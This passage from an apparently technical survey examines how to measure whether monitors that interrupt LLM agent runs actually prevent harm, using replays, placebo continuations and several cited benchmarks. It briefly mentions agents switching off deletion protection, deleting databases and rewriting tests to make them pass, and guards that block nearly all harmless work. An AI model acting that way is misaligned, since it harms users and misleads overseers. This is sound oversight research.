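3. They restore the same state again, carry out the agent's own original action instead, and let it finish the same number of times. These control runs are placebo continuations.
4. They subtract the harm in one set of runs from the harm in the other.

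The placebo continuations go through the same restoration, so any effect of restarting the agent appears in both sets and cancels out. They also measure overdiagnosis directly. For each flagged run i, let qᵢ be the share of placebo continuations that end in harm, and rᵢ the share that end in harm after the intervention. Then, over all flagged runs,

averted harm = sum of (qᵢ − rᵢ)

expected overdiagnoses = sum of (1 − qᵢ),

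where the second sum covers only alarms about real faults. Runs without an alarm add nothing to either sum, because the monitor left them alone.

In the invented database deletion, researchers could restore the run to just before step 6, where the agent switches off the deletion protection. Suppose they continue it ten times with a block and ten times without, and the agent deletes the database once with the block and three times without. The block then lowers the estimated chance of deletion from 30% to 10%. The estimated chance that the alarm was an overdiagnosis is 70%, because the agent left the database intact in seven of the ten runs without the block. Unlike a screening trial, a replay can give estimates for a single case.

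Without a control, a monitor gets credit for the agent's luck. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, took 55 flagged runs with wrong results and rolled each back to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. When Dubey told the agent which check it had failed, 45% of the runs recovered. When the agent simply tried again from the same point, 16% recovered. More than a third of the rescues would therefore have come from a plain retry. (This control is slightly more generous than a placebo continuation, because the agent gets to reconsider the action instead of repeating it.)

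### ReplayRCA: five monitors and 87 runs

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) applies the placebo design to a simulated online retailer. The agents, all small models, issue refunds, cancel orders, correct stock counts and write to customers. At the end of a run, a program compares the retailer's records with the correct result, down to the cent, so no judge has to decide whether the run succeeded. Any difference, such as a wrong refund or an incomplete e-mail, counts as a failure.

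Their measure of an intervention's effect is

causal repair = (1/5) × Σ Y(t, a′) − (1/5) × Σ Y(t, aₜ),

where t is the step, a′ is the replacement action and aₜ is the agent's own action. Y is 1 if a continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails, and each sum covers five continuations. Canale and Soulis average this over runs and report it in percentage points.

Five models served as blocking monitors. Before every refund, cancellation, e-mail, stock correction or declaration that the task was complete, the monitor read the run so far and either let the action proceed or replaced it with another. It could intervene only once per run and couldn't advise the agent. Each monitor watched 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 heading for success, without being told which were which. Every intervention incurred a 5-point penalty to represent the nuisance of an interruption.

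| Monitor | Failing runs interrupted | Causal repair in failing runs | Succeeding runs interrupted | Net score over all 87 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 | 2 of 25 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | +18.1 |

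Each of these monitors interrupted at least 95% of the failing runs, so a detection rate would barely distinguish them. Gemini 3.8 Flash helped most despite missing three of those runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol interrupted all of them and helped least. The difference between the top two monitors could easily be due to chance, but each did significantly better than at least one of the other monitors.

Canale and Soulis call every intervention in a successful run a false alarm. That category mixes false positives with overdiagnoses, because the agent may have made a real mistake that it would have corrected itself. The interventions did no measurable damage to these runs. Most of them replaced the agent's refund or e-mail with another one, and the agent then finished the job. In a system where interruptions are harder to recover from, the same interventions could do harm.

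The mix of runs also favours the monitors. When 62 of 87 runs are heading for failure, a monitor has few opportunities to raise a false alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked out for robot arms how many false alarms a monitor can afford before it would be better never to intervene. In simplified form,

break-even false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × net gain per failing run / cost per false alarm,

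where p is the share of runs heading for failure. GPT-6 Luna gains 32.9 − 5 = 27.9 points per failing run, and a false alarm costs 5 points. If 5% of a company's runs were heading for failure, the break-even rate would be 0.05/0.95 × 27.9/5, or 29%. Luna interrupted 32% of succeeding runs, so it would cost slightly more than it gained, while the other four would still come out ahead. In the benchmark's own mix, the break-even rate is above 100%, so Luna would have had a positive score even if it had interrupted every succeeding run.

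The break-even rate was much lower for the robots because a false alarm threw away a good attempt, while a correct alarm saved only the time left before a failed attempt ran out. Even a detector that flagged every failure immediately would have broken even with false alarms in only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. The real monitors passed on standard detection and timing scores in 61 of 75 verdicts, but none of 15 comparisons showed that acting on their alarms was better than never intervening. These comparisons counted only time and resets, so many more false alarms would be acceptable if a robot were about to break something.

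### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Canale and Soulis also gave 13 models the complete record of each failed run, told them that it had failed, and asked for one replacement action at any step. Four of these models had also been live monitors. GPT-6.1 Sol's causal repair was 45.2 points in this test, 14.5 points higher than its live result on the same runs (95% interval 5 to 23). For the other three, the difference between the two tests could be due to chance.

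Sol's live interventions came earliest, on average about 31% of the way through the run, but prevented the least harm. In 81% of them, Sol made the agent look something up instead of correcting the pending action, compared with 41% to 48% for the other monitors. The agent could read the right document and still make its mistake later, after Sol had used its one intervention. The choice of action may matter more than the timing, and a monitor that could intervene twice might lose nothing by acting early.

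Agreement about where a run went wrong was also a poor guide to preventing the failure. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87% of the failures, the highest rate, but ranked eighth of 13 in causal repair. None of the differences in causal repair between models was statistically significant, so its true rank could be higher. Still, many timing benchmarks use a language model's opinion of the decisive step as the correct answer, and a replay can check whether correcting that step changes the outcome.

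### One failed run and thirteen repairs

In one of the failed runs, a customer asks for the compensation he is owed for late deliveries. The agent reads the company's policies and his orders, issues four refunds at steps 39 to 42, e-mails him at step 43 and declares the task complete at step 44. The refunds are correct, and the only fault is the incomplete e-mail.

| Replacement action | Models that chose it | Successes with the replacement | Successes with the agent's own action | Causal repair |
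|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different e-mail | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 43: send a different e-mail | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up one of the orders | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up another order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash did damage by changing the refund. The agent's refund of €2.66 was correct, and the retailer's system can't reverse a refund, so no continuation could succeed after the overpayment. Without the intervention, the agent went on from step 42 to write an acceptable e-mail three times out of five. A benchmark that scored only timing would have rated this repair highly, because it came one step before the faulty e-mail. Gemini 3.8 Flash was also the best of the live monitors, so a monitor with a good average can still do harm in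 particular runs.

The placebo results also show that the chance of recovery depends on the step from which the run is restored. At step 42 the agent has not yet written its e-mail, so each continuation gives it a new chance to write a good one. Replaying step 43 sends the incomplete e-mail again, and the agent succeeds only if it then notices the problem and sends another.

With five continuations, these percentages are rough. An agent with a true recovery rate of 30% would fail all five placebo continuations about 17% of the time, and succeed in three or more about 16% of the time. The average over 62 runs is much more reliable than the result for any single run. A company that wanted to know whether a particular alarm was an overdiagnosis would need many more continuations of that run.

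### How often agents recover unaided

As a baseline, Canale and Soulis restored each of the 62 failed runs at a random step and replayed the agent's own action. The agent then succeeded in 27.7% of continuations. A monitor that intervened at random steps and did nothing useful could therefore have appeared to rescue more than a quarter of the failures.

The agent was most likely to recover unaided early in a run. At the steps the 13 models chose for their repairs, it did so in 19% of cases in the first quarter of a run, in 2% to 9% later, and never at the final step. This fits Welch and Black's point that earlier detection makes overdiagnosis more likely.

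The rate also varies greatly between kinds of work. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) studied multi-agent systems. A language model marked local errors in 50 failed and 50 successful runs in each of seven settings. The researchers restored each run at the marked errors and continued it both with the original step and with a corrected one.

| System and task | Failed runs that succeed with the original step | Failed runs that succeed with the correction | Successful runs that succeed again with the original step | Successful runs that succeed again with the correction |
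|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathChat, exam questions | 1.0% | 42.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| ChatDev, exam questions | 8.0% | 35.8% | 96.3% | 96.7% |
| MetaGPT, exam questions | 1.0% | 47.2% | 98.0% | 91.7% |
| MathChat, olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% | 82.0% | 78.0% |
| MathChat, school mathematics | 42.1% | 49.4% | 89.3% | 90.5% |
| Magentic-One, assistant tasks | 2.7% | 7.6% | 36.7% | 40.4% |
| MrlX, web research | 9.5% | 5.8% | 40.2% | 39.2% |

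Correcting errors helped more in MathChat's exam questions than in school mathematics, even though corrected runs succeeded more often in school mathematics (49.4%, against 42.0%). In school mathematics, 42.1% of failed runs succeeded when replayed with no correction (the placebo). Subtracting the placebo success rate for each leaves a gain of 41.0 points in the exam questions and a gain of 7.3 points in school mathematics that could be due to chance.

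Comparison with a placebo can also show that an intervention did not cause the failures that followed it. In the assistant tasks, only 36.7% of successful runs succeeded again when replayed with the original step, compared with 40.4% when replayed with a correction, so the failures came from the randomness of the agents and the web. But in MetaGPT's exam questions, success fell from 98.0% with the original step to 91.7% with the correction, so some of the corrections may have spoiled good runs.

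Errors that change the outside world are much harder to recover from than a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, which does no damage until someone uses it and which the agent can easily rewrite. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 such errors from agents' own runs, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. They restored each run to the state just after the error and let other agents continue. Across 12 models, only about 2% of unaided continuations repaired the damage and finished the task properly, and the best model's rate was 16%. These rates don't apply to agents' errors in general, because the researchers chose errors that left something to repair and proved that 15 of them could not be fully repaired.

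They also found that agents could pass the test of task success with the original error still in place. In one group of tasks, this happened in 40 of the 84 continuations that passed, and in some cases a duplicate payment remained. A placebo continuation that ends in "success" may therefore still contain the harm, and a study that relied on task success would count a necessary alarm as an overdiagnosis.

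For 30 runs, Dokme and colleagues checked state by state whether a repair was still possible. In nine, they could show exactly when repair became impossible, and it was always at the erroneous action. Only a blocking monitor could have prevented those errors from becoming permanent. In 14 others, repair was still possible at the end of the run, so a monitor that caught the error afterwards would have had plenty of time. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested whether known correct actions could still rescue failed runs. The share that could be rescued ranged from 7.6% for a coding agent to 87.4% for customer service at a telephone company, although the coding figure depended heavily on how they applied the repair.

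### Why ReplayRCA can't show how common overdiagnosis is

Canale and Soulis started with 124 failures and had the agent attempt each failed task twice more. They dropped the 46 failures where it succeeded both times. For each of the remaining 78, they went back to the first irreversible action and replayed the agent's own action five times. They kept the 62 runs in which the agent succeeded in at most one of the five replays. On average, these runs recovered 3.5% of the time from that point.

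This selection makes sense for comparing monitors, because runs that end differently every time give noisy scores. But it removes the failures that needed no intervention. A cancer trial that enrolled only patients with fast-growing tumours could measure a treatment's effect, but it would find almost no overdiagnosis. If the 62 discarded failures would have recovered 60% of the time, the average recovery rate over all 124 would be about 32% instead of 3.5%.

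*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard, is even stricter and includes a failure only if the agent fails the task on all three attempts. Its recovery rates therefore have the same limitation.

Overdiagnosis can also happen in runs that succeed. Huang and colleagues found at least one local error in 54.3% of the successful runs in their main collection. ReplayRCA includes successful runs only if the agent succeeded in at least four of five replays. That rule excluded 24 of the 65 candidates, including runs in which a real error only sometimes led to failure.

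To find out how common overdiagnosis is, researchers would have to randomly sample the alarms a monitor raises in ordinary work, before they know how the runs end, and replay each one with placebo continuations. The result would hold only for that agent and that work. Canale and Soulis found a hint that the rate changes as agents improve. They tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, which passed 92% of its tasks at the first attempt, but got only three that met their first condition from 210 attempts. In replay, the agent recovered from these without help 60%, 80% and 80% of the time. Three cases are weak evidence, but if they are typical, a larger share of the alarms about a strong agent's mistakes will be unnecessary.

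### When a replay is valid

A restored run is useful only if it continues as the original could have. Canale and Soulis repeat every recorded action up to the chosen step and check that each result matches the original byte for byte. This works because their retailer's systems contain no randomness. In real systems, tools fail unpredictably and other programs change the same files.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) showed in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that checking whether replays agree with one another can miss a failure to reproduce the original run. They saved 24 states from runs in which tools failed at random, made five copies of each, and continued them with a fixed script instead of a model. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and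 in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states contained all the data but not the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which call would fail. A call that had failed in the original could therefore succeed in every copy. When they also restored that position, the copies matched the original run in all 24 states.

Comparing the copies with each other could not have exposed this error, nor could comparing final results, which were the same throughout. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore propose a reporting standard in which researchers restore the run, change nothing, and publish how often the continuation agrees with the original live run. The comparison can be looser when a study reports only averages, such as averted harm. The restored runs then have to end in harm as often as live ones, within a margin the researchers set beforehand.

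Language models also add randomness. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, tried to reproduce 536 failures with the model at its least random setting. When they restarted each task from the beginning, the same failure recurred 67.97% of the time. This rose to 80.78% when they fed the agents the recorded results up to a chosen step and let them continue from there. Because about a fifth of these replays still turned out differently, researchers need several continuations both with and without the intervention.

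In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that replays predict live results. They studied agents that type commands in a sandbox, and two monitors that refuse a risky command and let the agent try something else. From a log of 7,200 runs without any blocking, they replayed only the runs in which a monitor would have refused a command. They then ran the monitors live. The replays had predicted the probability of harm to within the preset margin of 1.5 percentage points. They used half as many calls to the agent as a live test would have needed.

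The prediction failed when several agents shared a workspace and the replays started from a clean copy of it, because in live use each agent inherits what the others have left there. The log also has to record when each harm occurred, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the monitor would have intervened before or after the damage. Without the timing, the upper bound on harm calculated from the log was up to 2.5 times as high.

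Replaying a run without the intervention is much more work than asking a judge to imagine how it would have gone, but it is probably more reliable. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested judges' ability to imagine a second run on a related problem, deciding whether a reply contains another customer's data. This can be checked by running the same request again with different data in the other customer's account and seeing whether the reply changes. Judges who had to imagine the second run were right 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. With a real second run and the same rule for comparing the two, they were right 90.0% of the time. The value they imagined matched the real one in only 1.2% of cases.

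Xu designed the test so that a single reply contained no clue to the answer, which is why a more capable judge would do no better. The record of an agent's run usually contains clues, such as earlier mistakes that the agent caught by itself, so a judge may estimate the agent's chance of recovery better than a coin toss would. Measuring how much better requires real continuations of the run.

### What a replay leaves out

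Researchers can restore a database in a sandbox, but they can't recall an e-mail from a customer's inbox or reverse a trade on a stock exchange. They have to simulate such systems, so the result depends on how closely the simulation matches the real system. For agents that work with physical equipment, *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) recommends starting from a digital reconstruction of the observed state and labelling the experiment as based on a reconstruction. Anything the reconstruction omits, such as a half-open valve, will be missing from the runs both with and without the intervention.

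People are also hard to restore. Once an agent acts differently, a customer's recorded replies no longer fit the conversation. Dokme and colleagues therefore use a language model to play the customer and write new replies in each continuation. This keeps the conversation coherent, but a real customer might react differently, for example by losing patience, phoning the company or approving a dangerous action just to get the job done.

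A placebo continuation usually also leaves out the staff. If they would have noticed the problem without the monitor and stopped some of the damage, a replay that lets the agent continue unwatched will overestimate both the harm that would have happened without the monitor and the harm the monitor averted. Researchers could add a simulated staff member who steps in after a delay, but a realistic delay is as hard to establish as lead time.

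Harm can also appear after the run has ended. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same project. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each repair started from a correct copy of the code, but only 36.5% when it started from the code left by earlier repairs. A replay that stopped after the first repair would miss this damage. To catch it, researchers would have to continue both arms through the later tasks, which multiplies the computation required and gives chance differences more time to build up.

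A replay starts at an alarm, so it can't detect what a monitor changes before the alarm. Zhao and colleagues found that their replays no longer predicted live results when the agent's instructions mentioned the monitor. Measuring these earlier changes requires running whole tasks with and without the monitor.

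## Running the same tasks with the monitor on and off

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, ran three agents on 332 tasks, with and without a monitor that could intervene. They found that a monitor with excellent detection scores often made the agents perform worse.

### Recoveries and disruptions

Each task falls into one of four groups.

| | Fails with the monitor | Succeeds with the monitor |
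|---|---|---|
| Fails without it | No change | Recovery |
| Succeeds without it | Disruption | No change |

Let p be the share of tasks that fail without the monitor. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that become successes with it, and the disruption rate d is the share of successes that become failures. Then

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d,

which is positive when p is greater than d/(r + d), the break-even point.

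Vasudev and colleagues estimated these rates in a pilot with 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. The agent failed 89% of the time, the monitor rescued about 12% of the failures, and it spoiled about 56% of the successes. The break-even point is 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, so the monitor should help:

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, a gain of 4.5 percentage points.

A monitor that spoils more than half of the good runs can still improve the overall results here because there are so few good runs.

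The formula always holds for the runs from which r and d were counted, but it is a prediction when applied to other tasks. On the full set of 202 ALFWorld tasks, the same agent failed 94% of the time. The pilot's rates would predict a gain of 8 points there, but the best setting gained 2.8. The prediction had the right direction but was too large, perhaps because the pilot's disruption rate rests on very few runs. If the pilot ran each task three times, as most of the study did, the agent succeeded in about 16 runs and the monitor spoiled 9 of them. The 95% interval for that rate is about 33% to 77%, which alone puts the break-even point anywhere from 73% to 87%.

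### An accurate critic and a worse agent

The monitor, which Vasudev and colleagues call a critic, is a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it on 7,636 steps from agents' runs to predict whether a run would fail. Its AUROC (called AUC in CatchBench) was 0.94, meaning that it rated a failing example as more likely to fail than a succeeding one 94% of the time.

When the predicted chance of failure passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per run. The researchers tried both interventions with raw and with recalibrated risk scores, which makes four settings. The table gives the best result of the four for each agent, so it slightly overstates the critic's performance.

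| Tasks | Agent | Success without critic | Success with critic, best setting | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that need several facts) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | −2.3 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 0.0 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | −26.0 |
| GAIA (assistant tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | −4.4 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | −3.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | −30.0 |
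| ALFWorld (household chores) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | +2.8 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | +1.1 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | +0.5 |

Only the 2.8-point gain was statistically significant (p = 0.014, one-sided test). If that p-value was not already corrected for the four settings tried, a Bonferroni correction would raise it to 0.056. Vasudev and colleagues treat the result only as evidence of the effect's direction.

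On HotPotQA, every disruption hit an agent that would have answered correctly within its first two steps. In one case, the agent immediately gave the correct Cantonese slang term for Westerners, "Gweilo". After three interventions it gave the term in Chinese characters instead, which counted as wrong. In another, the agent could already name the star of *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*, but the critic's first intervention led the agent to search, the search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax-M2.1 gave no answer in 46.1% of HotPotQA runs with the critic and 3.3% without it.

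The researchers suggest forbidding interventions in the first two steps. That would avoid much of the damage on HotPotQA, but early interventions also seem to have produced the gain on ALFWorld. When the critic could intervene only late in the run, Qwen-3-8B completed 4.3% or 5.8% of chores, depending on the intervention, no better than without a critic.

### How much does accuracy matter?

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the critic's accuracy matters less than how the agent responds to being interrupted. Their figures support this only in part. AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks runs, not how often it raises false alarms at the threshold in use. In one pass through the 100 HotPotQA questions, the critic intervened three times on 78 of them, although Qwen-3-8B had answered 58 correctly without it. The critic must therefore have intervened three times on at least 36 of those 58 questions,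 which is too many false alarms to call it accurate.

To test whether the critic chose its moments well, the researchers also intervened at random, as often as the critic did. Qwen-3-8B answered 49.0% of questions correctly with random interventions, 51.0% with the critic, and 57.0% without interventions. The critic's timing therefore improved accuracy by two points at most. Even that gain is doubtful, because the model scored 54.7% with the same critic and settings in the main results, 3.7 points higher than in this test.

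Random interventions are a useful control because an intervention may help regardless of its timing. In *AEGIS*, Chen (2026) let a weak robot controller hand over to a stronger one when a probe of the weak controller's internal activations predicted failure. This rescued 10.1% of the 646 attempts that the weak controller failed on its own. Handing over at random moments rescued 5.1%, so about half of the rescues didn't depend on the prediction. The rescue rate covers only attempts that would have failed, so it doesn't count any that would have succeeded without the handover but failed because of it.

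Vasudev and colleagues also estimated how much a critic with perfect foresight could help by intervening only in runs that had failed without it. With d at zero, the gain is p·r. On HotPotQA, this was 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. The researchers take these small maximum gains as proof that better prediction has little to offer, although for MiniMax-M2.1 perfect prediction would turn a loss of 26 points into a gain of 4. Better prediction could therefore stop this critic from doing damage, even though it can't make the critic very useful.

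The ceiling also depends on the intervention. The standard warning said only that the action might lead to failure and asked the agent to reconsider. More specific interventions, such as naming the failed check or replacing the faulty action, worked much better in the replay studies, but more detail doesn't always help. When the agent's own model wrote the warning, Qwen-3-8B's success rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

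A larger critic might do better than this one, but the study doesn't show whether it would. A version with 14 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.93 at best, probably because the researchers had only a few thousand examples to train it on.

### Two runs of the same agent also disagree

An agent can fail a task on one run and succeed on the next with no monitor involved. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation using 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software repairs. One agent solved 34.4% of the repairs on average. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results varied between attempts on more than a third of the repairs.

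Setting the model's randomness to zero did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs at that setting, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched more widely and succeeded. If a monitor had been watching only the second run, it would have wrongly got credit for a recovery.

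The size of this error can be worked out. Let s be the agent's chance of succeeding at a given task, and v the average of s(1 − s) over all tasks. In two runs without a monitor, a share v of the tasks will on average fail the first time and succeed the second, and the same share will do the reverse. Someone who mistook the second run for a monitored one would calculate

r = v/p and d = v/(1 − p),

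net effect = p·(v/p) − (1 − p)·(v/(1 − p)) = 0.

The net effect is correct on average, but the recoveries and disruptions are products of chance.

For Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, Vasudev and colleagues report that always picking the better of two unmonitored runs would raise success from 57% to 68%. About 11 questions in 100 must therefore have gone right only in the second run, and about as many only in the first. So even with no monitor, a second run would appear to recover 11 of 43 failures (26%) and disrupt 11 of 57 successes (19%). In the comparison they describe in detail, the run with the critic had 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions, or 18 changed results. Chance alone would produce about 22 by this estimate, or about 11 by the estimate implied by another of their analyses. Chance could therefore explain between just over half and all of the changes.

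This matters most when a company applies the rates to other tasks. Suppose it mistook the chance rates of 26% and 19% for effects of the monitor and applied them to tasks that the agent fails 80% of the time. The formula would give a gain of 17 points for a monitor that does nothing.

Comparing two sets of runs by the same unmonitored agent shows how many recoveries and disruptions occur by chance. Engineers call this an A/A test. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) reports one for six measures of agent behavior, such as how often agents run tests. When the researchers split runs of the same agent into two halves, at least one measure falsely showed a difference in 30.5% of the splits. Three or more did so in only 0.8% of the splits, whereas three or more differed in 96.7% of comparisons between different agents.

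Vasudev and colleagues report no such test, although they ran each unmonitored agent on HotPotQA three times and so had the data for one. Their pooled counts also conflict with their main results, which is another reason to be cautious about r and d. The counts imply that GLM-4.7 failed 72% of its HotPotQA and GAIA tasks combined, but the main results show it failing 30% on HotPotQA and 66% on GAIA, so the combined rate can't be higher than 66%.

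The net effect can be measured without this correction, but only with enough runs. If chance changes 22 results in 100, the difference between two single passes has a standard error of about 4.7 points, and averaging three pairs of passes reduces it to 2.7. MiniMax-M2.1's loss of 26 points is too large to be noise, but Qwen-3-8B's loss of 2.3 points could easily be. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a 2-point difference on their 500 repairs takes about nine passes with each version, or 9,000 runs in all. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 passes with each version.

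### Restarts that raised success

Live interventions have also worked well. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) tested them in a two-agent detective game. One agent knows what the culprit looks like, the other knows what each of ten suspects looks like, and they exchange messages until the first agent accuses a suspect. The monitor is a simple classifier that measures how uncertain an agent is when it names a suspect. If the estimated chance of winning falls too low, the monitor restarts the game. With one restart allowed per monitor, win rates rose by 6 to 11 percentage points across the three models tested.

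The results for one model, Qwen-2.5-72B, include several controls.

| Version | Games won | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 59.8% | 23.9 |
| Restarts at random moments | 62.5% | 34.3 |
| Restarts triggered by the worst monitor | 62.0% | 30.6 |
| Restarts triggered by the best monitor | 70.1% | 31.7 |
| Best monitor, but only the flagged agent's step is redone | 56.6% | 20.1 |

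An intervention that gives an agent more turns may help only because the agent does more work. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) found this in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, which tested add-ons that help web agents remember earlier tasks. A plain agent allowed 15 steps instead of 10 did as well as or better than agents with the add-ons, often at a lower total cost. In the detective game, however, random restarts used more turns than the best monitor and achieved much less, so the monitor's timing must have contributed.

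This agent failed about 40% of its games, close to the 43% of HotPotQA questions that Qwen-3-8B got wrong, so the failure rate doesn't explain why one monitor helped and the other didn't. The intervention probably does. A restart wipes out the confused conversation and leaves no warning behind to make the agents doubt themselves. If all games are equally hard, a restarted game has the usual chance of success, 1 − p. Let t be the share of failing games that the monitor restarts and f the share of winning games that it restarts. Then

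gain = p·t·(1 − p) − (1 − p)·f·p = p(1 − p)(t − f).

The last factor, t − f, is Youden's J, the detection score from the timing benchmarks. With a clean restart, the gain in success is therefore proportional to J, and random restarts gain nothing because t equals f. In this game a perfect monitor would gain 24 points, and the actual gain of 10.3 corresponds to a J of 0.43.

A restart is clean only if nothing irreversible has happened. The two detectives only exchange information until someone makes an accusation, so they can start over before then. Barbi and colleagues also tried a fishing game in which the agents cannot undo a catch, so the monitor could restart only the latest discussion. For one model, the fish stock survived in 55% of games, up from 35%, but with only 20 games this could be chance. When interventions do more harm than good, Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a task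 twice and choosing the better result. This has the same limit, because if an agent deletes a database in one run, it is gone before anyone compares the two.

The choice of intervention also matters for monitors that guard against attacks. *ToolSafe* (2026) found that agents completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks when the guard ended a run at the first alarm. When the guard instead gave the agent feedback on the problem and let it continue, both safety and task completion could improve.

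### When a harm costs more than a spoiled task

A wrong answer to a trivia question harms nobody, and an agent that gives no answer is less dangerous than one that deletes a database. To apply the formula to harm, let p be the share of runs heading for harm, r the share of those harms that the monitor prevents, and d the share of all other runs that it spoils. If a harm costs as much as k spoiled tasks, then

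net benefit = k·p·r − (1 − p)·d,

and the break-even point falls to d/(k·r + d).

The next table uses the pilot's rates, r = 0.12 and d = 0.56, only as an illustration. In the last column, one in ten spoiled runs ends in a harm as bad as those the monitor is meant to prevent, for example when a block interrupts a transfer of customer records.

| Cost of a harm, in spoiled tasks | Break-even point if spoiled runs do no harm | Break-even point if one in ten does harm |
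|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 82% |
| 10 | 32% | 47% |
| 100 | 4.5% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 32% |

If interventions only waste work, giving harm enough weight justifies even a clumsy monitor. But if interventions sometimes cause serious harm, adding weight soon stops helping, because it applies to the harm the monitor causes as well as the harm it prevents. In this example, the monitor isn't worth using unless at least 32% of runs are heading for harm, however severe that harm is.

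*LEANGUARD* (2026) measures both sides for a guard that blocks tool calls. Across six kinds of work, direct attempts to make the agent break its rules succeeded 59.9% of the time without the guard and 2.5% with it. But the agent completed only 24.3% of its harmless tasks with the guard, down from 60.2%. If one run in ten is an attack, the guard is worthwhile when a successful attack costs more than about 5.6 spoiled tasks:

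(0.9 × 0.359)/(0.1 × 0.574) = 5.6.

If one run in a hundred is an attack, the figure is 62. That is a small burden when the harm is a leaked customer database, but it may be too large when the harm is only a forbidden discount.

In travel, finance and legal work, however, the agent with the guard completed none of its harmless tasks. A company could get the same protection in these areas by switching the agent off. A drop in harm should therefore always be reported with the amount of work the agent still does.

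Reducing abnormal behaviour doesn't have to mean completing fewer tasks. In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave a coding agent written rules drawn from earlier failures. They ran 100 tasks, each containing a trap, three times with the rules and three times without. Runs with abnormal behaviour, such as rewriting a test to make it pass, fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, while completed tasks rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. The rules were instructions, not a live monitor, but researchers could evaluate a monitor the same way.

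### Should harms caused cancel harms prevented?

In the earlier example of a thousand tidying jobs, the monitor saved three databases and destroyed one, which cut the losses from ten to eight. We can't tell this from the totals alone, because they would be the same if the monitor had saved two and destroyed none, or saved all ten and destroyed eight others.

Even a randomised trial, as *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) points out, shows only how outcomes are distributed in each group, not which outcome in one group belongs with which in the other. Researchers can therefore give only a range for the number of individuals harmed, the problem that *What's the Harm?* (2022) addresses. If H₀ of N jobs end in harm without the monitor and H₁ with it, then

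H₁ − H₀ (or zero, if that is negative) ≤ harms caused ≤ the smaller of H₁ and N − H₀.

For the databases this gives a range of 0 to 8 out of 1,000, which may be narrow enough to be useful. The range is too wide to be useful when outcomes are common. Qwen-3-8B's success rates of 57.0% and 54.7%, for example, mean the critic could have spoiled anywhere from 2.3% to 45.3% of the questions.

Researchers can get around this problem with agents, though not with patients, because they can repeat each job many times. If an agent loses the database in 1 of 50 runs of a job without the monitor and in 10 of 50 with it, the monitor makes that job more dangerous, even though nobody can say which of the ten losses it caused. Researchers can use a placebo continuation to make the same comparison from the alarm onwards.

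Even with perfect information, a company would have to decide whether to subtract the harms its monitor caused from those it prevented. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) argues for comparing average outcomes and shows that counting who is better or worse off can produce a circular ranking. In its invented example, outcomes for tuberculosis patients range from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects).

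| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 4 for five patients in six, 1 for the sixth |
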